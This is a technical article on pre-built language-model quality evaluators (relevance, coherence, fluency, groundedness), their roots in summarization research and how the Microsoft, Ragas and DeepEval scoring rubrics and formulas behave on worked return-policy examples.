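# Pre-built quality evaluators for language models and their limits as test tools

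## What a pre-built evaluator is and where its criteria come from

A pre-built quality evaluator is a software component that scores a language model's answer on one quality. A developer passes it the answer and any other texts the check requires. Four qualities are common: relevance (whether the answer addresses the question), coherence (whether its sentences fit together logically), fluency (whether it reads well) and groundedness (whether a given source text supports its claims). The makers of the library that supplies the evaluator have already defined the quality and fixed the scale, so the developer can call the evaluator from an ordinary unit test, a small automatic check that programmers run whenever they change their code.

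Unit tests usually check that a function returns an exact value, such as four when it adds two and two. This doesn't work for a language model, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the model may word it differently on each run. Many current evaluators therefore use a second language model, called the judge model, to read the answer. The evaluator sends the judge model a prompt containing the answer and a rubric, which is a written scale that defines each score, and then extracts a score from its reply.

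Microsoft's libraries for .NET, its platform for building applications, are a useful example because their source code is public. Every evaluator in them implements the interface defined in *IEvaluator.cs*. The evaluator takes the conversation so far, the answer, a connection to the judge model the developer picked, and optional extra texts. It returns one or more named scores, or an error message and no score if the answer is empty.

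### One question, four answers

Suppose a shop's website has an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning that the system first fetches documents and then has a language model answer from them. A customer asks, "What is the return policy?" The system fetches a single sentence: "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund." This sentence is the context, the source text on which the answer should be based. The model might then give any of these answers.

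- **A:** "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund."
- **B:** "Items can be returned within 60 days with the original receipt for a full refund."
- **C:** "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund. Return postage is free."
- **D:** "The shop is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Saturday."

A is right. B contradicts the context. D may be perfectly true, but the customer did not ask about it.

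The last sentence of C is an unsupported claim, because the context doesn't mention postage and so doesn't state, imply or contradict it. If the model made the claim up, it is also fabricated. It could still be true, since many shops pay for return postage. Whether this shop does is a question of factual correctness, which can't be settled from the context alone. Groundedness concerns only how far the context supports the answer's claims, so C is less grounded than A even if the shop does pay for return postage.

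### Counting shared words

The older way to score such answers uses a reference answer instead of a judge model. Someone writes an answer known to be correct, and a program counts how many words or word sequences the new answer shares with it. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the new text's word sequences that also occur in the reference, usually for sequences of one to four words, and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how much of the reference occurs in the new text. In the documentation for Foundry, its service for building AI applications, Microsoft defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer).

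The scores below for the shop's answers use A as the reference and ignore capitals and punctuation. They include a fifth answer that any customer would accept: "Bring your purchase back in the first 30 days, receipt in hand, and you get all your money back."

| Answer | Shared words | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (60 days) | 14 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| C (free postage) | 15 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
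| Correct paraphrase | 4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| D (opening hours) | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |

B differs from the reference in one word out of fifteen, and that word is its only error. The paraphrase is correct but scores about a quarter as high as B. A threshold is the lowest score at which a test passes, so any threshold that passes the paraphrase also passes B.

Summarization researchers found the same problem at scale. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues collected summaries of 100 news articles from 13 systems, had five people rate each summary, and compared the ratings with ROUGE scores. With one reference summary per article, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.08, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation. Adding reference summaries made the correlations slightly weaker, though it should have helped.

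Results vary more when the metrics rank whole systems by their average scores. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) found in *SummEval* that BLEU's ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ranking for coherence, but that one variant of ROUGE reached 0.71 for factual consistency. They suggest that the higher correlation arose because summarizers at the time copied heavily from the article. Copying usually keeps the facts right, and it also produces many long word sequences that match the reference. The result is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE would work for testing a chat assistant, which routinely rephrases.

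*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a judge to rate the *SummEval* summaries and reported an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L, a common ROUGE variant. But UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, reached 0.474 on the same data, and the *G-EVAL* method reached only 0.401 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as judge. So in 2023 the judge's lead over a purpose-built evaluator was modest and depended on having a strong judge.

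Developers probably adopted judge models as much for convenience as for accuracy. A judge model doesn't need reference answers, which take a lot of work to write for every new task, and a developer can switch to a new criterion by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt.

Some evaluators still measure word overlap. Microsoft added text-comparison evaluators to its .NET libraries as recently as August 2025 (Microsoft, *Exploring new Agent Quality and NLP evaluators for .NET AI applications*, 2025). They don't need to call a language model, and they suit outputs with little room for rephrasing, unlike a return policy.

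### Where the four criteria come from

The criteria are older than the judges. People drew them up for other people, who were grading machine-written summaries of news.

One source of criteria is the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared exercises in which research teams had their systems summarize the same documents. In 2005 it used questions about linguistic quality that later researchers borrowed freely. *MeanSum* (2018), a paper on summarizing customer reviews, took five of them, including grammaticality, non-redundancy, and structure and coherence, and treated all five as dimensions of fluency.

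Kryściński and colleagues used a different division, and it stuck. They asked their raters about four dimensions:

- relevance, the selection of important content from the source;
- consistency, the factual alignment between the summary and the source;
- fluency, the quality of individual sentences;
- coherence, the quality of all the sentences taken together.

Consistency was the criterion the field had neglected. ROUGE does not measure it, and researchers who added human ratings tended to ask about relevance and fluency. So Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen article-summary pairs by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them.

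*SummEval* then defined the four dimensions more fully, partly by quoting the DUC questions, and put each on a scale from 1 to 5. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each of the summaries that 16 systems produced for 100 articles. The experts' scores for one summary show why separate scores are useful. The summary described a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, and said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers, who gave it 3.2 and 2.8, separated the two dimensions less clearly. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had mistaken the repetition for a factual problem.

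Two of the four criteria changed on the way from news summaries to chat assistants. Consistency became groundedness, or faithfulness in several suites, but still means much the same thing, that the text should assert only what its source supports. Relevance kept its name but changed more in meaning, from picking out what matters in the source article to addressing the user's question. The prompt in Microsoft's *RelevanceEvaluator.cs* accordingly contains the question and the answer but not the context. Its score therefore cannot depend on the source text, although someone who knows the term from the summarization literature could easily expect it to.

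This sort of drift was already an old problem. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from two specialist conferences on text generation, published between 2000 and 2019, and recorded every quality that people had been asked to judge. The papers used 204 different names for these qualities. Grouping them by what the raters had really assessed left 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and "coherence" covered eight. Just over half of the papers defined none of the criteria they used.

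The exact counts deserve some caution because annotators had to judge what each paper had measured, and in trials their agreement on that question was low (between 0.12 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But low agreement among specialists trying hard to work out what "fluency" meant in a given paper supports the authors' complaint more than it weakens it.

*G-EVAL* reused the criteria almost word for word for machine evaluators. Its prompt for coherence contains *SummEval*'s definition, including the quotation from DUC. It also keeps an instruction that makes sense only for a human: "Please keep this document open while reviewing, and refer to it as needed." The judge prompts in *SCALES*, a September 2026 paper on evaluation pipelines, contain the same sentence, along with *SummEval*'s definitions of fluency and relevance.

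Microsoft's evaluators also show signs of the same origin. An earlier version of *CoherenceEvaluator.cs* defines coherence by how well the sentences "fit together and sound naturally", a phrase from the instructions given to the *SummEval* raters. Microsoft has since changed the definition and now describes the evaluator as a measure of readability and user-friendliness. Howcroft and colleagues found ten meanings for "readability" in their survey.

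The meaning of a "coherence" score depends on the prompt that produced it, and a library can change that prompt between versions without changing the label.

### From an answer to a number

An evaluator can score an answer against a criterion in several ways. The most direct is to call a judge model once with a rubric, usually on a scale of 1 to 5, and have it return a single score for the whole answer.

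A second method works through the answer piece by piece. The evaluator, generally with the help of a judge model, splits the answer into claims, meaning single factual statements, and checks each claim on its own. The score is the share that pass:

score = claims that pass ÷ all claims in the answer

Ragas and DeepEval, two open-source Python libraries, measure faithfulness in this way. In the shop example, answer A can reasonably be split into three claims: the customer has 30 days, the original receipt is necessary, and the refund is full. All three are supported, so A scores 1. B gets only the deadline wrong, so it scores 2/3, or about 0.67. C adds an unsupported claim about postage to the same three claims as A, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75, and D scores 0.

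A developer can inspect these scores. For example, a score of 0.75 comes with a list of four claims, one of which failed. But the scores depend on how the splitter divides each answer into claims. If it leaves the first sentence of each answer whole, B contains one claim, which is false, and its score falls from 0.67 to 0. C contains two claims, one of which passes, and its score falls to 0.5. Both scores fall even though neither the answers nor the context changed. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong deadline lowers the score as much as a wrong detail about the receipt.

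The third method uses a fine-tuned detector, a model trained further to make one judgement, such as whether a source supports a text. It needs no rubric because it learns its criteria in training. An early example, FactCC, is a classifier that predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source document. On a benchmark of factual consistency, Liu and colleagues found average rank correlations with human judgement of 0.371 for FactCC and 0.611 for a GPT-4 judge. This result provides little evidence about newer detectors, because FactCC is a small model from 2020.

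Microsoft sells a newer evaluator, Groundedness Pro, which runs on a hosted service. According to Microsoft's *GroundednessProEvaluator.cs*, its fine-tuned model "is expected to produce more accurate results" than an ordinary model, but the file gives no figure. The comments in the .NET code describe a score between 1 and 5, whereas the Foundry documentation describes a binary pass or fail. Anyone who moves a test from one to the other should check the actual output.

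### Inside one rubric call

Microsoft's *FluencyEvaluator.cs* contains one of the simplest rubric calls, because judging fluency requires only the answer. Suppose a test gives the evaluator answer B.

The evaluator first checks that the answer is not blank. It then builds two messages for the judge model. The first, the system prompt, tells the judge that it is an expert in evaluating the quality of responses and will receive a definition, some data and some tasks.

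The substance is in the second message, which opens with a two-sentence definition of fluency. The rubric comes next, with five levels from "Emergent Fluency" at 1 to "Exceptional Fluency" at 5. Each level has a short description and two sample responses for the judge to compare the answer with. The data follows the rubric, and here it is only the text of B. The message ends with the tasks. The judge should reason briefly step by step, then give a very short explanation, and then a whole-number score. Each part goes between its own pair of numbered tags, so that the evaluator can extract the score without interpreting the judge's prose.

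Microsoft sends this prompt with the temperature at 0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is, and at 0 the model picks the most likely continuation at each step, which makes repeated runs more alike. The reply is limited to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because the score comes last, a judge that used all 800 tokens on reasoning would never reach it, which may be one reason the prompt asks it to be brief.

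The evaluator reads the number between the last pair of tags in the reply and stores it under the name "Fluency", along with an interpretation of whether the score is good or bad. B should get the same Fluency score as A, because the two differ in only one numeral and both are in flawless English.

Some research supports two features of this design, the first of which is the reasoning step. The *G-EVAL* prompt ended with a form for "scores ONLY". Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found this suboptimal because asking the judge to explain its rating consistently improved its agreement with human raters. Their judge was the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the size of the benefit for current models is unknown, but Microsoft's format is consistent with the finding.

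The other feature is the whole-number score, and here *G-EVAL* has the more refined method. Liu and colleagues noticed that judges tend to settle on one favourite digit, often 3 on a five-point scale, and rarely give decimals even on request. Many answers of differing quality therefore tie. Their remedy was to look at how probable each score was and take the weighted average:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

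If a judge assigns a probability of 10% to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the weighted average is 4.2, while the most likely score is 4. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by asking the same question 20 times at a temperature of 1. Microsoft's evaluator asks once and keeps the digit. This takes much less computation, but a judge that splits its probability between 3 and 4 can produce the same result as one that puts all of it on 4.

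Microsoft leaves the remaining choice, which model to use as the judge, to the developer. In the comments of the fluency, relevance and groundedness evaluators, it says that it tested the prompts against GPT-4o and tuned them for that model, and it warns that results can be "especially poor" with a smaller or local model. Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, a developer who uses a current model very likely has a more capable judge, but the comments give no assurance that the prompts work well with it. A more capable model could still apply the same five levels more strictly or more leniently than GPT-4o.

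### Which suites offer what

The table lists the main text-quality evaluators in Microsoft's two suites. Microsoft documents the .NET libraries as packages that work with any .NET test framework, and Foundry offers a similar set of evaluators in a hosted service. The last column lists the texts that the .NET version needs besides the answer.

| Criterion | .NET libraries | Foundry | Texts needed besides the answer |
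|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Judge model, 1 to 5 | Yes | Question |
| Coherence | Judge model, 1 to 5 | Yes | Question |
| Fluency | Judge model, 1 to 5 | Yes | None |
| Groundedness | Judge model, 1 to 5 | Judge model, 1 to 5 | Context; question optional |
| Groundedness Pro | Fine-tuned model, 1 to 5 | Hosted service, pass or fail | Context and question |
| Completeness | Judge model | Yes (preview) | Reference answer |
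| Word overlap | BLEU, GLEU, F1 | The same, with ROUGE and METEOR | Reference answer |

Developers outside Microsoft's ecosystem can also use pre-built evaluators. Ragas and DeepEval are for Python, promptfoo is a command-line tool for testing prompts and models, and Spring AI, a Java framework, includes evaluators. The evaluators' names vary between suites, but they all depend on their inputs. A tool can't measure whether a context supports an answer unless it receives that context.

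The last column is therefore worth reading first. An evaluator that receives only the answer cannot tell B from A, however good its judge, and adding the question helps only with D. To catch the wrong deadline or the free postage, the evaluator needs the context or a reference answer. If a developer forgets to pass the context, Microsoft's *GroundednessEvaluator.cs* reports an error without calling the judge.

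## Relevance

Relevance is the degree to which an answer addresses the question. It is separate from correctness, because answer B addresses the customer's question about returns as directly as A does but gets the deadline wrong. It is also separate from completeness, which is whether the answer contains everything the question calls for. "You have 30 days" is relevant and correct, but incomplete for a customer who has thrown away the receipt.

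Makers of evaluators mostly exclude correctness from relevance but disagree about completeness. In *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the library, Es, James and colleagues (2023) disregard factual accuracy but lower the score for incomplete or redundant answers. In *GroUSE*, a set of 144 tests for evaluators, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) score completeness separately and tell the judge model that missing information doesn't reduce relevance. Microsoft has its judge assess "accuracy, completeness, and direct relevance" together. An incomplete answer such as "You have 30 days" could therefore get full marks for relevance from one evaluator and a middling score from another.

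### Microsoft's five levels

Microsoft's evaluator has the judge rate relevance on this scale:

| Score | Type of response | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | Off topic |
| 2 | Incorrect | Attempts an answer but includes wrong information |
| 3 | Incomplete | Omits key details |
| 4 | Complete | Accurate, with all essential details and nothing extraneous |
| 5 | Comprehensive, with insights | As 4, with additional relevant insights or elaboration |

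Level 2 is hard to apply because it is for responses that are wrong "based on the provided information", and the prompt provides only the question and the answer. Unless the answer contradicts itself, the judge can recognize an error only from what it learned in training. It would probably catch an answer that put the first Super Bowl in 1976, since the correct year, 1967, is common knowledge. It has no such knowledge of one shop's return deadline, so B looks as good as A.

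One of Microsoft's examples of an incorrect response has the same problem. The system is asked when two firms completed their merger and replies, "The merger was finalized on April 10th." Nothing in the prompt shows that the date is wrong. A judge that generalized from this example might mark down short, specific answers that are correct.

The judge's knowledge can also be out of date. If an answer correctly reports a rule that changed after the judge's training, the judge may give it a 2. This would be a false alarm, meaning that the evaluator fails a good answer.

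A relevance score can include correctness if the judge has something to check the answer against. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition for RAG systems, uses a "relevance (correctness)" scale on which only a correct answer can get the top score. Its judge is given the retrieved documents and, if there is one, a reference answer.

### How the rubric rewards elaboration

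Microsoft's examples for levels 3, 4 and 5 answer the same questions in increasing detail. For example, when asked what topics a conference will cover, the level 3 response names renewable energy and climate change, and the level 4 response adds "sustainability practices". The level 5 response also describes the conference as "bringing together global experts to discuss these critical issues".

The prompt contains no conference programme and no source for the global experts. If the conference has only two topics, the level 3 response is complete and the level 4 response is wrong. The three responses to the other question, about a new restaurant's food, follow the same pattern. They grow from 7 words to 13 and then 23, and the last one adds that the restaurant aims for "an authentic Italian dining experience".

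An invented detail can therefore raise the score. A move from 4 to 5 affects any comparison of average scores between two versions of an assistant. A move from 3 to 4, like the one for the third conference topic, can turn a failed test into a passed one if the threshold is 4. The examples teach the judge to reward padding, though a strong judge may well discount it when it is obvious, and the rubric alone can't show how often judges reward it.

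Other rubrics treat additions differently. The *Response Relevance Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, also has five levels, but they measure only how far the response addresses the question. A mostly relevant response with minor tangents scores 0.75 out of 1.

### Ragas: from the answer back to the question

Ragas doesn't ask a judge to rate relevance. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it would fit, three by default. A second model, called an embedding model, then converts each of these questions and the customer's real question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the real one:

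relevance = [cos(g₁, q) + cos(g₂, q) + … + cos(g_N, q)] ÷ N

Here q is the embedding of the real question, g₁ to g_N are the embeddings of the generated questions, and cos is cosine similarity:

cos(g, q) = (g · q) ÷ (|g| × |q|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

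Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The example below uses invented two-number embeddings for questions that a model might write from answer A. Each embedding has length 1, so the division changes nothing.

| Question | Embedding | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the return policy?" (real) | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| "What are the rules for returns?" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
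| "How long do I have to return an item?" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| "Do I need a receipt for a refund?" | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 = 0.80 |

The average is 2.76 ÷ 3 = 0.92. Answer A scores below 1 even though every word of it is relevant, because some of the generated questions are narrower than the customer's.

Real scores behave the same way. Ragas' current documentation page, *Response Relevancy*, shows a score of 0.917 for a correct, direct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl. Muller and colleagues found a score further below 1 for an answer about why the Pantheon's dome is so solid. Ragas gave it 0.723, although their annotators considered all of it relevant. An answer about Pluto and Neptune that the annotators considered about 80% relevant got 0.673. These scores differ by only 0.05, so a threshold that fails the padded answer can at best barely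 pass the fully relevant one.

The code also contains a rule that the formula doesn't show. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a paper on answering questions about legal documents, reports that Ragas multiplies the score by 0 if the answer is noncommittal, such as "I'm not sure". AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation, specifies that the score becomes 0 only if the model marks the answer as noncommittal in every generation.

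This rule can dominate the average. When the legal researchers removed the multiplier and recalculated the scores for one set of contracts, both prompts they were comparing scored around 0.9. The original scores had differed mainly because one prompt produced noncommittal answers more often. Generating five questions instead of three hardly changed the scores.

### DeepEval: the share of relevant statements

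DeepEval scores relevance as it scores faithfulness, statement by statement, but here the judge model decides whether each one is relevant to the question:

relevance = relevant statements ÷ all statements

Ragas has no such breakdown for relevance. DeepEval's current documentation page, *Answer Relevancy*, lists GPT-5.4 as the default judge and 0.5 as the default threshold, so an answer can pass with half of its statements off topic.

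The order of the statements doesn't affect the fraction. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a user who asks, "Can I cancel within 30 days?" The model explains the whole policy and doesn't answer the question directly until the third paragraph. If the judge rates every statement about the policy as relevant, DeepEval gives the answer a perfect score.

DeepEval now also has a mode in which a separate model, Jev, assesses the whole answer at once. Jev checks whether every statement is relevant, whether the answer directly addresses the question, and how much of the answer is relevant. The score is the average of the three results, with the first counted twice. Suppose an answer contains three statements about returns, which are relevant, and one about opening hours, which is not. The statement count gives 3/4, or 0.75. If Jev's results are 0.1, 0.9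 and 0.8, the new mode gives (2 × 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.475. With the default threshold, the answer passes by statement count but fails in the new mode.

### The four answers

The table shows the scores expected for the shop's answers, based on the prompts and formulas. These are the scores a judge would give if it followed its instructions, so a real judge's scores may differ.

| Answer | Microsoft | Ragas | DeepEval |
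|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 4 | High | 3/3 = 1 |
| B (60 days) | 4 | High, as for A | 3/3 = 1 |
| C (free postage) | 4 or 5 | High, perhaps slightly below A | 4/4 = 1 |
| D (opening hours) | 1 | Low, but probably above 0 | 0 |

The three methods identify D but not B, as does any evaluator that receives only the question and the answer. Changing the deadline does not change the answer's topic or the questions it would fit.

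The evaluators differ slightly on answer C. Under Microsoft's rubric, the sentence about postage can count as an additional relevant insight, and C then scores higher than A. With Ragas, one of the generated questions might be about postage, which would lower the average a little. DeepEval's judge should accept the sentence, since postage is part of returning something. A stricter judge might reject it, but the score would still be 0.75. HexDocs' *Answer Relevancy Metric*, the documentation for a third-party version of the evaluator, describes an additional verdict, "idk", for ambiguous supporting information like this.

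In a similar example from DeepEval's documentation, a customer asks what happens if some shoes don't fit, and the system replies, "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." Both the refund and the lack of extra cost are relevant to the question. The evaluator isn't given the shop's refund policy, so the answer passes whether or not it is true.

### Hard cases

Evaluators differ most on how to score an honest "I don't know". Suppose the customer asks who pays for return postage and the context doesn't mention it. The best answer is that the policy doesn't cover it. Ragas gives a noncommittal answer 0, the lowest score it normally produces. Microsoft's rubric has no level for such an answer, so a judge could defend either a 1 or a 3. DeepEval's documentation lists hedging among the causes of a low score. The scale in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* gives "I don't know"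 a 0 and an answer that misses the question a −1. Muller and colleagues leave relevance undefined if the answer states that no document answers the question.

*Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from the monitoring software maker Langfuse, recommends failing every refusal, even an appropriate one, and counting refusals separately, because an assistant could otherwise become more cautious without any change in its relevance score. That is a good reason to count refusals separately but a weaker one to fail them, since failing them can favor invented answers. For example, suppose an assistant gets ten questions, two of which its documents can't answer. If it admits this both times and scores 0.9 on the rest, its Ragas average is 0.72, because Ragas scores refusals as zero. The average would be about 0.9 if it instead invented two answers on the right topic.

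*All for law and law for all* reports a similar result with GPT-4o mini. The relevance score favoured a basic prompt over one written for legal questions, although the legal prompt did better on faithfulness. Leaving honest refusals out of the average, as Muller and colleagues do, avoids this problem if someone also checks whether each refusal was justified.

A correct one-word answer causes a different problem. If the customer asks, "Do I need the receipt?", then "Yes" is a complete answer. But Ragas generates its questions from the answer alone, and "Yes" fits almost any yes-or-no question, so the generated questions could have low similarity to the real one even though the answer is relevant. DeepEval's judge does compare the statement with the real question, but an answer with a single statement can score only 0 or 1. Microsoft's definition of level 4 fits the answer, but all its examples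 at that level are full sentences with several details, which might lead a judge to give a 3. A simple pass-or-fail judge like Langfuse's should pass the answer, because it sees the question and answer together and is instructed to ignore length.

The relevance metrics in Ragas and DeepEval pass a confident wrong answer by design. *RESIN* (2026), which uses the Ragas score to evaluate a RAG system, states that an incorrect answer can still be relevant if it directly addresses the question. If B promised returns within 900 years instead of 60 days, its Ragas and DeepEval scores would hardly change. Microsoft's judge might give the 900-year version a 2, because no shop makes such an offer, but still give the believable 60-day version a 4.

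Questions with a false premise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the customer asks, "How do I get my refund after 45 days?" A good answer corrects the premise: "You can't. The shop accepts returns only within 30 days." A bad answer accepts it: "Bring the item and the original receipt to the shop." A model would probably generate a question about the deadline from the good answer and a question about how to get a refund from the bad one. The second question is closer to what the customer asked, so Ragas would score the bad answer higher. DeepEval would probably give both answers 1. Microsoft's judge has no policy that would expose the false premise, and could rate the correction as incomplete because it gives no instructions. Only a groundedness evaluator, which checks the answer against the context, can show that the bad answer is misleading.

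### What a relevance test catches

Relevance tests are good at finding answers that avoid the question or drift from it. An assistant might respond to the question about returns with "Our friendly team is always happy to help!" This reads well and contains no false statement about the policy, but it should score badly under all three methods. Langfuse considers non-answers the most common failure in question-answering systems and support chatbots, though it gives no figures.

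Relevance evaluators also catch some errors that occur before the model writes anything. If the search step fetches the shop's opening hours instead of its return policy, the model may summarize them accurately and produce answer D. D would be fully grounded in its context, but the relevance evaluator detects the failure because it compares the answer with the question.

Evaluators are less consistent when an answer addresses only half of the question. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the question is where France is and what its capital is, and the answer is "France is in western Europe." The questions Ragas generates from this answer are only about location, so they are less similar to the original question and the score drops. Microsoft's rubric should give the answer a 3, and Langfuse's fails it. DeepEval gives it a perfect score because its only statement is relevant and the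 missing capital is not counted as a statement.

The scores are most useful for comparing versions of the same assistant on the same questions. Small differences in a Ragas score may still come from the method. In two experiments in *ragR* (2026), annotators rated all 30 answers fully relevant, while a Ragas-style score averaged 0.95 in one and 0.88 in the other. A sudden fall after a prompt change is more informative, particularly if the developer reads the failing answers to see whether the assistant is now going off topic or only admitting what it doesn't know.

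## Fluency and coherence

Fluency is the quality of an answer's language, including its grammar, spelling, vocabulary and phrasing. Coherence is the logical order of its ideas and the connections between them. A text can have either one without the other. Suppose the shop's assistant explains how to return an item in these two ways:

- Shuffled: "The shop then refunds the full price. Bring it to the counter with the item within 30 days. First, find your original receipt."
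- Ungrammatical: "First, you finding original receipt. Bring it at counter with item inside 30 day. Shop then refund full price."

Every sentence in the shuffled text is grammatical, but "then" and "it" refer to things the customer hasn't read about yet. The ungrammatical text has errors in every sentence, but a customer could still follow its steps. Ideally, a fluency evaluator would fail only the ungrammatical text, and a coherence evaluator would fail only the shuffled one.

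Microsoft's definitions of fluency and coherence overlap. The fluency prompt in Microsoft's .NET library covers "grammatical accuracy, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence, and overall readability", and four of its five levels mention coherence. A judge that follows this prompt should mark the shuffled text down for fluency even though its grammar is perfect. If an answer's fluency score drops, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the grammar or the order is at fault.

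### The coherence rubric

An earlier version of Microsoft's coherence prompt uses a scale of one to five stars. One star means the answer "completely lacks coherence", three stars mean it is "partially coherent", and five stars mean it has "perfect coherency". These descriptions explain very little, so the judge has to rely on the examples, one for each level. Asked about a favourite indoor activity, the one-star answer is "I like pizza. The sun is shining." A two-star description of a film includes the sentence "The actors eat cake." An answer about the benefits of exercise gets three stars because it ends with "Trees are green."

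None of the examples has its sentences in the wrong order. The weak answers contain sentences that don't belong, which is partly a matter of relevance. A judge could therefore give the shuffled text a high score without contradicting any of the examples.

Newer descriptions of coherence also overlap with other criteria. Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators*, which documents the evaluators in its Python toolkit, defines coherence as "the logical and orderly presentation of ideas" but adds that a coherent response "directly addresses the question". Under this definition, answer D (the opening hours) should lose marks even though it is one tidy sentence. Microsoft's *CoherenceEvaluator Class*, which covers the .NET version, describes text that "reads naturally, flows smoothly" and resembles human language, which is closer to fluency. The Strands Agents coherence evaluator checks for contradictions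 and gaps in reasoning. An answer that promised 30 days in one sentence and 60 in the next should score badly on the Strands evaluator, but it might read naturally enough to meet the .NET description.

One of Microsoft's sample results looks like a false alarm. The question is where Marie Curie was born, and the response is "According to wikipedia, Marie Curie was not born in Paris but in Warsaw." The response names the right city in a single sentence, but the judge gives it 2 for coherence, a failing score, on the grounds that it lacks a clear structure and doesn't answer directly.

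### The fluency rubric and the plain answer

The level names in Microsoft's fluency rubric resemble those used to grade language learners. The last column gives the length of the two sample responses at each level.

| Score | Name | What the rubric describes | Sample length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergent | Pervasive errors, fragments, largely incomprehensible | 6 and 8 words |
| 2 | Basic | Frequent errors, limited vocabulary, short sentences | 8 and 9 words |
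| 3 | Competent | Clear and coherent, occasional errors, perhaps little complexity or variety | 11 words each |
| 4 | Proficient | Varied vocabulary, complex and well-structured sentences, minor errors allowed | 19 and 21 words |
| 5 | Exceptional | Flawless grammar, sophisticated vocabulary, complex and varied sentences, eloquence | 25 and 30 words |

From level 1 to level 3, the samples improve mainly because the errors disappear. "My town small" is at level 2, while "I'm planning to visit friends and maybe see a movie together" is at level 3. Neither level 3 sample contains an error, although the description allows occasional ones, so any further improvement has to come from style. The level 4 samples use subordinate clauses to give reasons, such as why someone became an engineer. One of the level 5 samples begins, "Globalization exerts a profound influence on cultural diversity", and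 continues for another 22 words.

The rubric can rank a long sentence with a small mistake above a short sentence with no mistakes. Judges already tend to favour long answers, and this rubric adds a preference for ornate prose.

Answer A, "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund", has 15 common words, one clause and no errors, so level 3 fits it best. If the pass mark is 4, the evaluator fails the correct answer for being plain. B has the same structure and should also get a 3. C adds another plain sentence, "Return postage is free", which doesn't make the answer more complex.

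Two sample results in Microsoft's documentation support this reading. The response "No, Marie Curie is born in Warsaw" gets 3 for fluency because, according to the judge, it is grammatically correct but "lacks complexity and variety in sentence structure". The judge missed that "is born" should be "was born". The longer answer about Warsaw also got 3, for the same reason. These are only two results, and another judge might give higher scores, but here the judge applied the rubric as written.

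To meet a pass mark of 4 with A, a developer could have the assistant write, "Customers who retain the original receipt may return merchandise within 30 days, thereby securing comprehensive reimbursement of the purchase price." This version contains the same information but is harder to read. Lowering the pass mark to 3, the default in Microsoft's Python toolkit, avoids this problem but also allows answers with occasional grammatical errors to pass.

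A different rubric would solve the problem without either compromise. The fluency rubric in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a 5 if all sentences are "well-formed and easy to read", so Answer A should get full marks. The judge prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) goes further and rules out "not polished enough" as a fluency defect. The same answer could therefore score 3 or 5 for fluency, depending on the rubric.

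### Whether judges keep the criteria apart

Clear definitions help only if the judge follows them. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with planted errors in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways. Each kind of damage targeted a particular quality. Judge models then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria.

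A judge that distinguishes between the criteria should lower the scores for the damaged quality and leave unrelated scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues recruited 40 human annotators to check, on a sample of the texts, which scores each error should affect. With the most detailed definitions, the annotators' judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale.

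| Planted error | Fall in fluency | Fall in coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Unsuitable connecting words, such as "therefore" | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.98 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 |
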